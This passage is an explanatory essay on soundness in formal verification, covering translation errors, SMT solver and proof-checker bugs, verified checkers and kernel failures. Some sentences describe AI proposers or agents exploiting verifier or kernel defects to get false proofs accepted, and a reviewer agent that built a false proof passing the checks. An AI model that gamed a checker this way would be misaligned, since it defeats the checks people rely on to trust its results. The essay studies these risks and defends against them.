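Other software translates the source code into the formulas that a solver checks. If those formulas describe a slightly different program, a candidate can meet all three conditions and the solver can answer correctly while the real program still reaches a bad state.

Most verifiers translate in stages, as compilers do. In the usual design, a front end translates the source program into an intermediate verification language, a small language made for proofs, and a back end proves the translated program correct, typically by turning it into formulas (Ling, Dardinier and colleagues, 2026, *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)*). Several front ends can share one back end. Prusti (for Rust) and Nagini (for Python), for instance, both use an intermediate language called Viper, while Dafny uses one called Boogie.

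### One loop, stage by stage

A C program has one variable, x, an unsigned 32-bit integer that starts at 0. Each iteration of its loop adds 3 to x, and something outside the program decides whether the loop continues. The claim is that x is never 2, and a proposer suggests the candidate invariant x mod 3 = 0.

The front end first replaces the loop with a short sequence of statements that covers one arbitrary iteration. The sequence checks the candidate on entry. A "havoc" statement then gives x an arbitrary value, which stands for its value after any number of iterations. The sequence then assumes the candidate, checks the claim, runs the loop body once and checks the candidate again.

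Next, a verification-condition generator turns the sequence into a single formula, working backwards from the last statement. At each statement it computes the weakest precondition, which is the least demanding condition that guarantees that every check from that point on succeeds. Dijkstra introduced the idea in the 1970s. If Q is the condition computed so far, the rules are:

- For "assert A", the new condition is A ∧ Q.
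- For "assume A", it is A ⇒ Q.
- For "x := e", it is Q with e written in place of x.
- For "havoc x", it is "for all x, Q".

The table shows the result for the loop. The statements run from top to bottom, but the generator fills in the right-hand column from the bottom up.

| Statement | What must be true just before it |
|---|---|
| x := 0 | 0 mod 3 = 0, and for all x, if x mod 3 = 0 then x ≠ 2 and (x + 3) mod 3 = 0 |
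| assert x mod 3 = 0 | x mod 3 = 0, and for all x, if x mod 3 = 0 then x ≠ 2 and (x + 3) mod 3 = 0 |
| havoc x | For all x, if x mod 3 = 0 then x ≠ 2 and (x + 3) mod 3 = 0 |
| assume x mod 3 = 0 | If x mod 3 = 0 then x ≠ 2 and (x + 3) mod 3 = 0 |
| assert x ≠ 2 | x ≠ 2 and (x + 3) mod 3 = 0 |
| x := x + 3 | (x + 3) mod 3 = 0 |
| assert x mod 3 = 0 | x mod 3 = 0 |

The formula in the top row is the verification condition. It contains the three conditions of the soundness theorem: the candidate is true at the start, it excludes the bad state, and each step preserves it.

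In the last stage, the generator writes the negation of this formula in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers. It has to declare a type for x and choose an SMT-LIB operation for each + and mod.

### A valid proof of a different program

Suppose the generator declares x as an SMT-LIB integer, which has no upper limit. The solver returns "unsat", and the verifier reports that x is never 2.

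In the C program, x reaches 4,294,967,295, the largest value it can hold, after 1,431,655,765 iterations. Iteration 1,431,655,766 adds 3 and x wraps round to 2, so the claim is false. The proof is correct, but it applies to a program in which x can grow forever.

If the generator declares x as a 32-bit value, the same candidate fails the preservation condition. The solver returns x = 4,294,967,295, the only value at which the condition fails. No other candidate could prove that x is never 2, because x does reach 2. Since 3 and 2³² have no common factor, x takes every 32-bit value before it returns to 0.

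The earlier loop, which adds 4, would not have revealed the error. Its invariant "x is a multiple of 4" holds even after x wraps around, because 4 divides 2³², so a verifier with the wrong type for x would still correctly report that x is never 30.

One remedy is to use 32-bit values throughout. Another is to keep unbounded integers and insert, before each addition, a check that the result will fit. Here the check is that x + 3 is at most 4,294,967,295. The candidate x mod 3 = 0 is not enough to prove that this check passes, so the verifier does not report the claim as proved. Boogie's own integers are unbounded (Losavio, Paganoni and Furia, 2025, *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics*), so the front end has to apply one of these remedies.

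The opposite mistake is to represent Python's unbounded integers with 32 bits. A verifier that did this could prove that x never exceeds 4,294,967,295, even though x would eventually exceed that value in a Python version of the loop.

Division can cause a similar error. In C, dividing −1 by 5 gives 0 with remainder −1. Philipp notes that SMT-LIB uses Euclidean division, which gives −1 with remainder 4. If a generator replaced C's remainder operation with SMT-LIB's, the verifier could prove that a remainder is never negative, which is false in C.

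Mistakes in the earlier stages can be just as serious. Suppose the front end omits the havoc statement for x, even though the loop changes x. Then x is still 0 when the sequence checks the claim, so the verifier examines only the first iteration. It would accept x mod 3 = 0 as proof that x is never 3, although x is 3 after one iteration. Ling and colleagues' rules for translating loops therefore require the list of changed variables to include every variable the loop changes. The list may include others, because an unnecessary havoc only discards information.

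The generator could also treat the final assert as an assume, which would turn A ∧ Q into A ⇒ Q and remove the preservation condition. The candidate "x ≠ 3" is true at the start and excludes the bad state, so it would then pass as proof of the false claim that x is never 3.

### Exact numbers and floating-point numbers

Proofs about neural networks and physical systems often use real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which round after each operation. Over the real numbers, the loop "while x < 20,000,000 do x := x + 1", with x starting at 0, terminates. Its ranking function is 20,000,000 − x, which is positive whenever the loop runs and falls by 1 each time. But if x is a 32-bit floating-point number, it stops growing at 16,777,216 and the loop never ends. The format cannot represent 16,777,217 exactly, so adding 1 rounds back to 16,777,216.

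The same gap can affect a neural network if the solver treats its weights and sums as exact. This is harmless when the network serves only as a certificate, because the proof concerns the exact function and nobody needs to run it. If the network steers a vehicle, the proof has to allow for the rounding errors that occur when it runs.

A certificate with some slack can absorb these errors. The barrier B that a language model proposed for Cao and colleagues' running example is 0 on a circle of radius 1, where it rises at a rate of at least 0.3. If each control input were wrong by at most e, the rate would change by at most 2(|x₁| + |x₂|)e, which is at most 2.83e on that circle. The barrier would therefore still work with errors of 0.1 in each input, far more than ordinary rounding produces. A barrier with a guaranteed rate of one billionth would tolerate almost no error.

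### A model estimated from data

For a physical system, the formulas include equations of motion, which may also be wrong. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates these equations from a single recorded trajectory, then verifies a neural barrier certificate against the estimate. The paper assumes that the next state is a weighted sum of terms from a known list, called the dictionary, with unknown weights. Each recorded step gives one linear equation per state variable, so a trajectory with as many independent steps as terms is enough to determine the weights.

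Their certificates apply to systems that move in discrete steps, and they allow B to rise temporarily. In the main example, B is at most 0 at the initial states and above 0.1 at the unsafe ones. One step may raise B by up to 0.1, but B must be no higher after two steps than before them. B therefore never exceeds 0.1, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. The dictionary has six terms, including e^(−x₁) and sin² x₁, and the trajectory has length 7. dReal found a counterexample to the first network. The researchers retrained the network with 20 extra points from around the counterexample, and dReal then returned "unsat".

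That "unsat" applies to the estimated model. It carries over to the real system if the data contain no noise, the recorded steps are independent enough to determine the weights, and the dictionary includes every term in the true equations. The last assumption is the hardest to check. Suppose the true rule replaces x with x², but the dictionary contains only x. A recorded step from 0.5 to 0.25 then gives the model "the next x is half of x", which fits the data perfectly. A solver would confirm that an x starting between 0 and 2 never exceeds 2 in this model, although in the true system an x of 2 becomes 4.

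A second recorded step, from 0.25 to 0.0625, would have contradicted the model, so it helps to record more steps than the dictionary has terms. Wooding and colleagues wrote down the equations for their case studies themselves and then treated them as unknown. The dictionary was therefore certain to contain the right terms, so the case studies do not test that assumption.

The main example has another mismatch. The solver checks only states in which x₁ and x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, and the theorem assumes that the system never leaves this square. But under the paper's equations, a system that starts in the permitted state x₁ = 1.5, x₂ = −1 leaves the square at the eleventh step, when x₁ passes 2. The checked conditions do not apply outside the square, so the certificate alone does not rule out that the system later re-enters it and reaches the unsafe states inside.

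### An encoding that fails

Source programs can differ from their translations in more than arithmetic. A Python program can add a field to an object while running, but in Viper every field exists from the start. One translation therefore gives each Python field two Viper fields, one for its value and one recording whether the program has created the field. Ling and colleagues study when such changes of representation are safe.

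Their clearest failure involves permissions, which verifiers for concurrent programs use to prevent one thread from changing data that another is using. In Viper, writing to a memory location requires the full permission of 1, while reading requires only a positive fraction. Some source-level methods instead count permissions in units, with one unit per reader and no limit on the number of units. A front end might encode k units as the fraction 1 − 1/2ᵏ. One unit then becomes 1/2, two become 3/4, and the fraction stays below 1 however many units the readers hold.

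The fractions don't add correctly. Two readers with one unit each hold two units together, which should be 3/4, but their fractions add up to 1. Ling and colleagues give a method that takes references to three objects and one unit of permission for each. If all three references point to the same object, the method asserts "false", which always fails. The source language allows this case. In the translation, however, the method would hold three halves of a single permission, which is impossible, so the verifier treats the case as unreachable and accepts the method.

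A smaller fraction per unit only means more references are needed. Another encoding uses an unspecified fraction f, with the rules that f is positive and k × f is below 1 for every whole number k. No number satisfies both rules, so the encoding assumes a contradiction, although this contradiction is harder for solvers to exploit.

To prevent such errors, the framework requires that the encoding of a combined permission equal the sum of the encodings of its parts, and that the translation not split permissions in ways the source language forbids. For example, if the source language has indivisible permissions, a thread that hands its permission for a location to another thread should lose access to that location. If the translation requires it to hand over only "some positive fraction", the thread can keep half and go on reading.

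Ling and colleagues proved in Isabelle that if a translation meets their requirements, every program that passes verification has a valid proof at the source level. They applied the theorem to three translations modelled on existing verifiers. They also traced several previously reported soundness bugs in Prusti, Nagini and VerCors, a verifier for concurrent programs, to violations of the requirements. Representing rational permissions as real numbers is also a violation and can break the theorem for some complicated assertions, but they do not expect it to compromise results in practice.

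### Three million random programs

A theorem about a translation does not rule out bugs in the software that performs it. Losavio and colleagues looked for such bugs in Boogie by generating three million random programs. They ran the programs according to a formal definition of a small part of the language and compared the outcomes with Boogie's verdicts. One million of the programs were generated so that they had no naming or type errors. Most of the others contained such errors, and Boogie caught all of them.

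An assertion failed at runtime in 667,408 programs. Boogie rejected 667,397 of these and timed out on the other 11, so it accepted none. If we treat the programs as a random sample, we can be 95% confident that Boogie would accept fewer than about 1 in 220,000 incorrect programs from the same generator.

That is good evidence for programs of this kind, but they are simple. Each has a single procedure, whole numbers and Boolean values, and no arrays. None has a loop invariant, because correct and useful invariants for random loops are hard to produce, so the experiment did not test how Boogie handles a proposed invariant. It also could not have found the wrap-around error, because the programs were already in Boogie's language and the reference definition also uses unbounded integers.

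Boogie also rejected a fifth of the correct programs, about 65,000. In one of them, a variable s starts as false, so the loop "while s" never runs, yet Boogie reported that an assertion inside the loop might fail. The havoc step probably explains this. The loop body assigns to s, so without an invariant Boogie discards the fact that s was false. When Losavio and colleagues switched on Boogie's own search for invariants, it accepted this program and about three-quarters of the others it had wrongly rejected.

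### Proving the translator or checking each translation

Proving the translation software correct is a stronger remedy than testing it. Rhee, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Peregrine* for an intermediate language for programs that process network packets. Their tool checks whether two programs behave identically, such as the versions before and after compiler optimisation, by turning the question into a formula for Z3. They proved in the proof assistant Rocq that the formula faithfully represents both programs.

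The attempt to prove this exposed two errors. The first affected rules that carry out a list of operations when a condition is true. The language tests the condition once, at the start, but the translation tested it again before every operation. For the rule "if h = 0, set h to 1 and then g to 1", a real run sets both variables, but the formula described a run that sets h and then skips g, because h is no longer 0. The second error made the formulas accept packets that a real run would reject. Because of these errors, the verdicts could have been wrong even if Z3 had answered every query correctly.

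Rhee and colleagues suggest pairing the tool with a machine-learning system that proposes faster versions of a program, since the tool would reject any that behave differently from the original. Proofs make up about 30% of the code, roughly 6,500 lines. The language is unusually simple because it has no unbounded loops. The proof starts from Peregrine's own language, so it doesn't cover the software that translates other languages, such as the widely used P4, into it. That software has only been tested, and the researchers still trust Z3 to be correct.

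The alternative is to leave the translator unproved and check its output each time it runs. The translator then has the role of the proposer, and the check has that of the verifier. The translator may contain any number of bugs, but a wrong translation should fail the check. This approach suits large existing verifiers, whose developers would otherwise have to update a proof whenever they changed the code. Philipp reports that Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers validated runs of Boogie this way in 2021, for a subset of the language, from the removal of loops to the final verification condition. With two colleagues, the three have since done the same for Viper's translation into Boogie.

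### Checking Verus's last step

Philipp (November 2026) applied the method to Verus, the verifier for Rust. Verus translates a program through two intermediate languages, VIR and then AIR, before it produces SMT-LIB formulas for Z3. Philipp's validator covers the step from AIR to SMT-LIB:

1. It reads the AIR program from Verus's log.
2. It computes the verification condition again, independently of Verus.
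3. It compares the result with the formula that Verus sent to Z3, ignoring differences in names that do not affect the meaning.
4. It writes out the text it has approved, and separate checkers certify the solver's answer for exactly that text.

An Isabelle proof shows that if the verification condition is valid, no assertion in the AIR program can fail. The validator accepted all 3,726 formulas from 20 Rust packages and rejected all 36 deliberately altered translations in its test suite. The packages were the project's own examples and checkers, so the 100% acceptance rate does not predict how the validator would do on other Verus code.

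The formal definition of AIR had to pass independent review by other AI agents before the project's own agents could finalize it. Four of the six reviews found faults, although the validator reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, a reviewer constructed a false proof that passed the entire process. The validator and one of the checkers split a specially written name into symbols differently, so they accepted the same text but parsed it as two different formulas.

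A simpler example is that SMT-LIB allows a name to appear with or without vertical bars, so x and |x| are the same variable. The formula "x > 0 and |x| < 0" therefore has no solution, but a program that treated x and |x| as two variables would find one. Philipp's system now uses the same rules for splitting text in both places, and a comparison on two million generated and altered inputs showed no disagreement.

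The validator cannot detect a mistake that Verus makes before reaching AIR. Philipp knows of three such bugs in the version he used, and each lets Verus accept a false statement in ordinary code that contains no unproved assumptions. Two involve types that refer to themselves in a way that can create a logical paradox. Verus is meant to reject these types, but its check misses a definition that goes through another Rust feature. The third makes Verus treat two different bit-shift expressions as equal.

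In all three cases, Verus produces a formula that is unsatisfiable, Z3 correctly answers "unsat", and the validator confirms that the formula matches the AIR program. Philipp's checkers do not use the affected features, and every answer his system accepts also has to pass a checker built without Verus. Other Verus users do not have that second check. To validate the earlier stages, someone would first have to write a formal definition of what Verus's source language means.

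## Solvers, proof certificates and proof checkers

Even if the formulas match the program exactly, the verdict depends on the solver's results. If the solver returns "unsat" when a counterexample exists, a false candidate can pass.

### Which wrong answers do harm

A proposer might submit "x is a multiple of 4 below 32" to prove the false claim that x is never 32 in the small loop. This candidate fails only the preservation condition, and only at x = 28, one of 4,294,967,296 possible values. A solver that missed this value and returned "unsat" would complete a proof of the false claim.

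A wrong "sat" does less harm than a wrong "unsat". Suppose the solver rejects the good candidate x mod 4 = 0 and gives x = 8 as a counterexample. The verifier loses a proof but accepts nothing false, and the same is true of a timeout or crash. Unlike an "unsat" answer, a "sat" answer also comes with a value the verifier can try. Here, trying it exposes the mistake, since 8 and 12 are both multiples of 4.

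When a solver returns "sat", a verifier should replay the execution with the solver's values before reporting the program as faulty, in case those values are wrong. A "sat" answer also needs checking when the verifier tests whether any input satisfies a precondition, because a wrong answer would hide a specification that is vacuously true.

### Errors in Z3 and cvc5

In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) tested Z3 and cvc5, the two SMT solvers that program verifiers mainly use. Their tool has GPT-4 read the documentation for each theory and write a program that generates random terms in that theory. The tool then takes formulas that have triggered solver bugs, replaces some of their parts with the generated terms, and runs both solvers on the result. If the solvers disagree, it evaluates the formula with the values from the "sat" answer. If the formula is true, the "unsat" answer was wrong.

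About ten million test formulas led to 45 bug reports, 43 of which developers confirmed. The reports covered 35 crashes, six invalid models and four soundness bugs, of which three were in Z3 and one was in cvc5. An invalid model means the solver correctly answers "sat" but returns values that don't satisfy the formula. The verifier would then correctly reject the candidate but send the proposer a misleading counterexample. A soundness bug is a wrong "sat" or a wrong "unsat", and only a wrong "unsat" could let a false candidate through, so perhaps not all four bugs could do so.

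Most of the bugs affected only development versions, but three in Z3 had been present for more than six years. Those three may be crashes, like most of the others. The results don't give an error rate for everyday use, because the tool started from formulas chosen for having triggered solver bugs before.

In 2026, Philipp found that Z3's default configuration returned "unsat" for a satisfiable formula. The formula requires that a set B be a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}, that B contain 0, and that the union of B with itself have four members. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies it. With certain non-default options, Z3 also wrongly returned "unsat" for a formula about whole-number division. Z3's maintainers closed all three of Philipp's reports within three days, two of them with a fix.

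Ordinary queries about invariants do not reach either defect, because Verus never sends Z3 a finite set and does not switch on those options. Program verifiers use only a small part of what a solver offers. In *Sundance*, Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a solver with just the features they thought verifiers needed, mainly linear arithmetic, equality, data types and a simple treatment of "for all". Those features covered 91% to 97% of the queries in their test sets from three verifiers.

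Only 11 of the bugs that Sun and colleagues found were in new or solver-specific theories, so about three-quarters were in older parts of the solvers. The proposer also influences which parts a query reaches, because it chooses the operators in the candidate. If a tool let candidates mention finite sets, a model's guesses could trigger any bugs in Z3's set code. Restricting candidates to a short list of operators, as LLM2Cert does, also reduces this risk.

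### A refutation in two steps

Shah and colleagues counted 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5. Proving either solver correct would be an enormous task, and developers keep changing them. Instead, the solver can output a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much smaller program, the proof checker, can check step by step.

The simplest certificates are for formulas whose variables can only be true or false. Philipp gives an example with two variables, x and y, and four clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". The solver reports that no choice of x and y makes all four clauses true. Its certificate adds two clauses, each with a hint listing the earlier clauses to use, in order.

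| Number | Clause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y | The formula |
| 2 | x or not y | The formula |
| 3 | not x or y | The formula |
| 4 | not x or not y | The formula |
| 5 | x | Certificate, hint 1, 2 |
| 6 | The empty clause | Certificate, hint 5, 3, 4 |

To check clause 5, the checker assumes that it is false, so x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So x must be true whenever the four original clauses are, and the checker accepts clause 5. To check clause 6, the empty clause, the checker starts from clause 5, which makes x true. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false, so the checker accepts clause 6. The empty clause has no alternatives that could make it true, so accepting it means that the original clauses can't all be true together.

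An LRAT proof includes hints that identify which clause to use next, so the checker never searches for one. The older DRAT format leaves out these hints, so its checkers have to find the right clauses themselves. LRAT checkers are simple enough that people have proved several of them correct.

Without clause 4, the formula would have a solution, with x and y both true. The solver could still write clause 6, but the checker would find no contradiction and would reject the clause. No other certificate of this kind would work either, because every clause the checker accepts is true in every solution of the formula, and the empty clause is never true. This argument has the same form as the theorem about invariants. Whenever a certificate passes the check, the formula has no solution, so the solver, like the invariant proposer, does not need to be trusted.

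### What an SMT certificate adds

Verification conditions also contain numbers, arrays and statements about all positions in a list, so their certificates need more kinds of step. Shah and colleagues work through a loop that finds an upper bound u for a list a of numbers. The loop goes through the list one position i at a time and replaces u with a[i] if a[i] is larger. The invariant is that u is at least as large as every number checked so far, that is, a[j] ≤ u for every position j below i.

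To check preservation, the solver searches for a case in which the invariant holds before an iteration and fails afterwards. In such a case, some position j₀ ≤ i holds a number greater than the new u. If j₀ is below i, then a[j₀] ≤ u by the old invariant, and the new u is no smaller. Otherwise j₀ equals i, and the new u is at least a[i]. Either way, a[j₀] cannot be greater than the new u, so the solver returns "unsat". This short argument uses five kinds of reasoning.

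| Step | In the example | What a checker must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Call the offending position j₀ | The name is new |
| Quantifier instance | Apply the invariant to j₀ | The result is the invariant with j₀ in place of j |
| Case split | Either j₀ < i or not | The clause steps, as with x and y |
| Arithmetic lemma | If i ≤ j₀ < i + 1, then j₀ = i | The lemma is true of all whole numbers |
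| Equality lemma | If j₀ = i, then a[j₀] = a[i] | Equal positions give equal entries |

The arithmetic and equality lemmas are theory lemmas, clauses that are always true because of what numbers or equality mean. For linear inequalities, a certificate can justify a lemma with a list of multipliers. Suppose the lemma is that x ≤ 2y, y ≤ 3 and x ≥ 7 cannot all hold. Rearranging the inequalities and multiplying them by 1, 2 and 1 gives x − 2y ≤ 0, 2y ≤ 6 and −x ≤ −7. Their sum is 0 ≤ −1, which is false. Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, which is easier than finding them.

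Solvers also rewrite a formula before solving it, for example by replacing x + x with 2x, and a certificate has to justify those changes too. Certificates often have gaps here, because someone has to program a justification for every shortcut in a large solver.

Writing proofs also slows solvers down. Shah and colleagues ran several solvers on 4,086 queries from Verus. Without proofs, Z3 solved nearly all of them, as expected, because the queries came from projects already verified with it. With proofs switched on, Z3 solved 82.7% within 10 seconds and 97.7% within 60. Sundance, which writes a proof for every "unsat", solved 86.7% and 90.2% within the same limits.

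Several tools already produce or check SMT proofs. cvc5 can write proofs in more than one format, including Alethe. Carcara checks Alethe proofs and fills in missing detail, while lean-smt replays cvc5's proofs inside Lean. According to Philipp, the existing checkers are either unverified and skip some steps, or cover only part of what solvers do. *Flex* (2026) presents a solver that looks for invariants itself and produces proofs that Lean can check. Most program verifiers still trust the solver's result without checking a proof.

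### Two checkers for every answer

Philipp's system accepts an "unsat" result only if it comes with a certificate that passes a verified checker. No human reviewed the code or proofs that the AI agents wrote.

For each certificate format, the agents first define in Isabelle what the formulas mean and which steps are allowed. They prove that if a certificate is accepted, the formula has no solution, and Isabelle then generates a checker from those definitions. Other agents write a faster checker in Rust, which Verus verifies against a line-by-line copy of the definitions. A modified Z3 writes the certificates. If it cannot justify a step, it marks the step as a hole, and the checkers reject any proof that depends on a hole.

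Verus relies on Z3, so the Verus proof that the fast checker is correct depends on the solver that the checker is supposed to check. Philipp therefore certifies the Z3 results behind that proof as well. The checker generated by Isabelle does not depend on Verus or Z3, and it has to accept the same certificates, which keeps the argument from being circular.

The system certified all 3,726 queries from the 20 Rust packages on which Philipp also tested the validation of Verus's translation. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of them. The other 16 involve fixed-width machine numbers, which only one chain of tools handles. It turns each query into a formula about individual bits, and a verified checker then examines an LRAT proof like the one for x and y. If a verifier represented x as a 32-bit value, the small loop's arithmetic would also be checked this way.

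Checking all 20 packages took 1,345 seconds, including validation, about as long as the 1,405 seconds Verus took to verify them. But this result depends heavily on one package, the SMT checker itself, which took 1,291 seconds to verify and 743 to check. The other 19 packages took 114 seconds to verify and 602 to check, about five times as long. These times are rough because Philipp measured them on a laptop that was also doing other work.

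Like the validation, the perfect coverage is weak evidence about other code, because the agents built the certificate format for these packages. The project's three checkers account for 3,533 of the queries, and an agent wrote eight of the 17 example packages to explore Verus's features before designing the format. The format doesn't cover queries with strings, for instance, so they would go uncertified. Some proofs would be lost as a result, but no false proof would be accepted.

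### Bugs in proof checkers

A proof checker can be wrong too, and Philipp found defects in three. One of them, lrat-check, accepts the empty clause with no hints. The clauses "x or y" and "not x or y" are both true when y is true, so a certificate containing only the empty clause should fail, but lrat-check reports it as verified.

The defect in drat-trim, a widely used checker for proofs without hints, is that it reads a number with a leading zero as octal, as some programming languages do, so 010 becomes 8. A formula in the standard file format can require variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, with the second requirement written as −010. drat-trim reads this as −8, which makes the formula appear to require variable 8 to be both true and false, and wrongly accepts a one-line proof that the formula has no solution.

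With an unverified checker, a false property usually passes by accident only if the solver wrongly answers "unsat" and its faulty certificate happens to trigger a bug in the checker. Someone who writes certificates to deceive needs only the checker bug. Philipp's verified checkers rejected all the bad certificates.

The proof of a checker does not cover everything the checker does. Philipp's team of agents at first proved only the checking, not the step that reports the result. When they swapped the two exits of one checker, so that it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected, the altered program still passed verification. They then extended the proof up to the point where the program prints its verdict, and Verus rejected all 23 alterations of this kind that they tried. The few lines that print the verdict remain unproved, and the system protects them against changes instead.

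### A valid proof of the wrong problem

A certificate can also be correct and still prove nothing about the query. SMT scripts can open a scope, add conditions, and close the scope, which removes those conditions. Philipp gave Sundance a script that requires x = 1 inside a scope, closes the scope, requires x = 2 and then requests a solution. The answer should be x = 2. Sundance kept both conditions and returned "unsat", along with a proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified proof checker accepted the proof because it is valid. Sundance's developers plan to fix the problem.

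This mistake would make a verifier unsound if it used scopes to check several conditions in turn. To prove the entry condition for the small loop with the candidate x ≠ 32, the verifier has the solver search for an x equal to both 0 and 32. None exists, so the condition holds. If the solver kept those two requirements after the scope closed, it would find no counterexample to any later condition. The verifier would therefore accept the candidate as an inductive invariant and conclude that x never reaches 32.

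A checker must read the original query itself and check that the proof starts only from conditions in force when the solver answered. Philipp's SMT checkers do this. If a certificate uses any other assumption, they report which assumptions the certificate refutes but do not count the query as certified.

### Small kernels

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle have long separated finding a proof from checking it in a similar way. Cao and colleagues distinguish Lean, which establishes that a derivation exists, from a solver, which establishes that no counterexample exists. A person, a search program or a language model can supply the derivation, and the kernel, a small part of the system, checks it before it is accepted.

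Lawrence Paulson's Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) traces one version of the idea to Robin Milner's work half a century ago. Milner designed a programming language in which "theorem" can be a protected data type. Only the kernel's functions, which carry out the rules of inference, can create a theorem. The rest of the system can have any number of bugs without compromising soundness, since it can only create theorems by calling those functions. Isabelle works this way. Lean also keeps the complete proof, so other programs can recheck it.

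In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted the proof, although it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check part of a definition. Lean's front end would have caught the fault, but the proof bypassed it by sending the definition directly to the kernel. A version of nanoda, a separately written checker, that was a week out of date also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug.

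Some users suggested blocking that direct route to the kernel. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, rejected this because an attacker could bypass the front end in other ways, and the kernel has to reject a bad definition itself. For the same reason, Quokka filters its candidates instead of relying on its prompt.

Paulson doubts that rechecking is worth the memory it uses. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and in this case nanoda had failed too. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence for using a second checker, although people had gone looking for these faults. The second checker also has to be written separately. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the Collatz bug because its developers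 had copied that part of the official kernel's design.

The Lean developers' next step was to verify the kernel itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that the AI model Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. A second checker, con-ron, is a Rust translation of con-leche with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. Since the two use different compilers, a compiler bug is unlikely to affect both in the same way.

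In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The worry behind his work was that exploiting a bug might be easier for an agent than writing the proof.

After a kernel accepts a proof, the question of what the proof proves remains, as it did with Sundance. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes tests for AI-generated Lean proofs, including comparing the theorem with the intended statement. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 17-million-line AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed these tests within a day of its release in November 2026.

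### What is still trusted

Philipp lists the parts of his system that still have to be correct, including Isabelle's kernel, Verus's front end and the programs that read the queries. The specifications, parsers and output code total about 13,500 lines. That is far less code than Z3 has, but the count excludes Isabelle, Verus and the compilers.

A parser error can lead to a false proof. For example, if the parser reads "x ≥ 5" as "x > 5", then "x ≥ 5 and x ≤ 5" appears to have no solution. When Philipp's agents deliberately made 18 changes to the parser for machine numbers, its original tests missed 15, and three of those, including one of this kind, could have led to false proofs. The agents added 101 tests, which catch all 18 changes. For most other formats, Philipp can compare two separately written parsers, but there is only one for machine numbers.

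A checker's compiler can also introduce errors, as can the code the checker relies on while it runs. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, a security company, September 2026) demonstrated this. A defect in Lean's code for cutting up text, which is not part of the kernel's logic, made Lean display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed the defect. They also offer a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, instead of continuing and possibly giving a wrong answer.

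Every checker runs on a physical machine, and Philipp's guarantee does not cover attacks on the hardware or the operating system. Rerunning the check on a second computer would probably expose a temporary memory fault, but it would not expose a design flaw that both processors share.

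## When the verifier can err

Even a carefully checked verifier may contain an undiscovered defect. If it occasionally accepts a candidate wrongly, the theorem no longer rules out a false verdict, and the risk of one depends on how many candidates the proposer sends and how it chooses them.

### A million attempts at a false claim

Suppose a claim is false and the verifier wrongly accepts each candidate invariant for it with probability e, independently of the others. The verifier rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − e)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − e)^N. If e is 0, the probability of a false acceptance is 0 for every N. If e is one in a million, that probability is about 0.01% for 100 candidates and about 63% for a million.

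Someone who relies on an accepted program needs to know the chance that it is unsafe, which also depends on how many of the submitted programs are safe. Suppose that 90% are safe and the verifier accepts half of those, or 45% of all submissions. With a million attempts per program, it also wrongly accepts 63% of the unsafe programs, or 6.3% of all submissions. The unsafe share of accepted programs is then 6.3/(45 + 6.3), about 12%.

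| Attempts per program | Chance that a false claim passes | Unsafe share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 12% |

These inputs are illustrative, and an e of one in a million would be hard to confirm. A test of Boogie on three million random programs could only show that Boogie's e was probably below 1 in 220,000, and none of those programs contained a proposed invariant. The table also keeps the accepted share of safe programs at half, although more attempts would normally prove more of them. If the verifier accepted every safe program, the 12% would fall to about 7%.

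More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept something, but they do not make an accepted candidate more likely to be correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* for programs that a language model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to show that the proposer's quality matters too. If a verifier accepts every correct candidate and 1% of the wrong ones, about 1% of accepted candidates are wrong when the proposer is right half the time, and about 50% are wrong when it is right 1% of the time. With a sound verifier, no accepted candidate would be wrong in either case.

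### What e measures

Most verifiers are close to deterministic, so resubmitting a candidate usually gets the same answer. Zhang (2026) makes this point about test suites in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, noting that they accept the same wrong program every time they run on it. So e is the proportion of one proposer's candidates that trigger a defect in the verifier, not a chance event inside it.

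Suppose a solver that checks every value except x = 28 is used to test the false claim that x is never 32 in the small loop. There are eight candidates of the form "x is a multiple of 4 below L", where L is 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 32. Each fails preservation only at x = L − 4, so the verifier wrongly accepts only the one with L = 32. The value of e is 1/8 if a proposer picks one of the eight at random, 0 if it suggests only remainders, such as x mod 8 = 0, and 1 if it is designed to exploit the defect.

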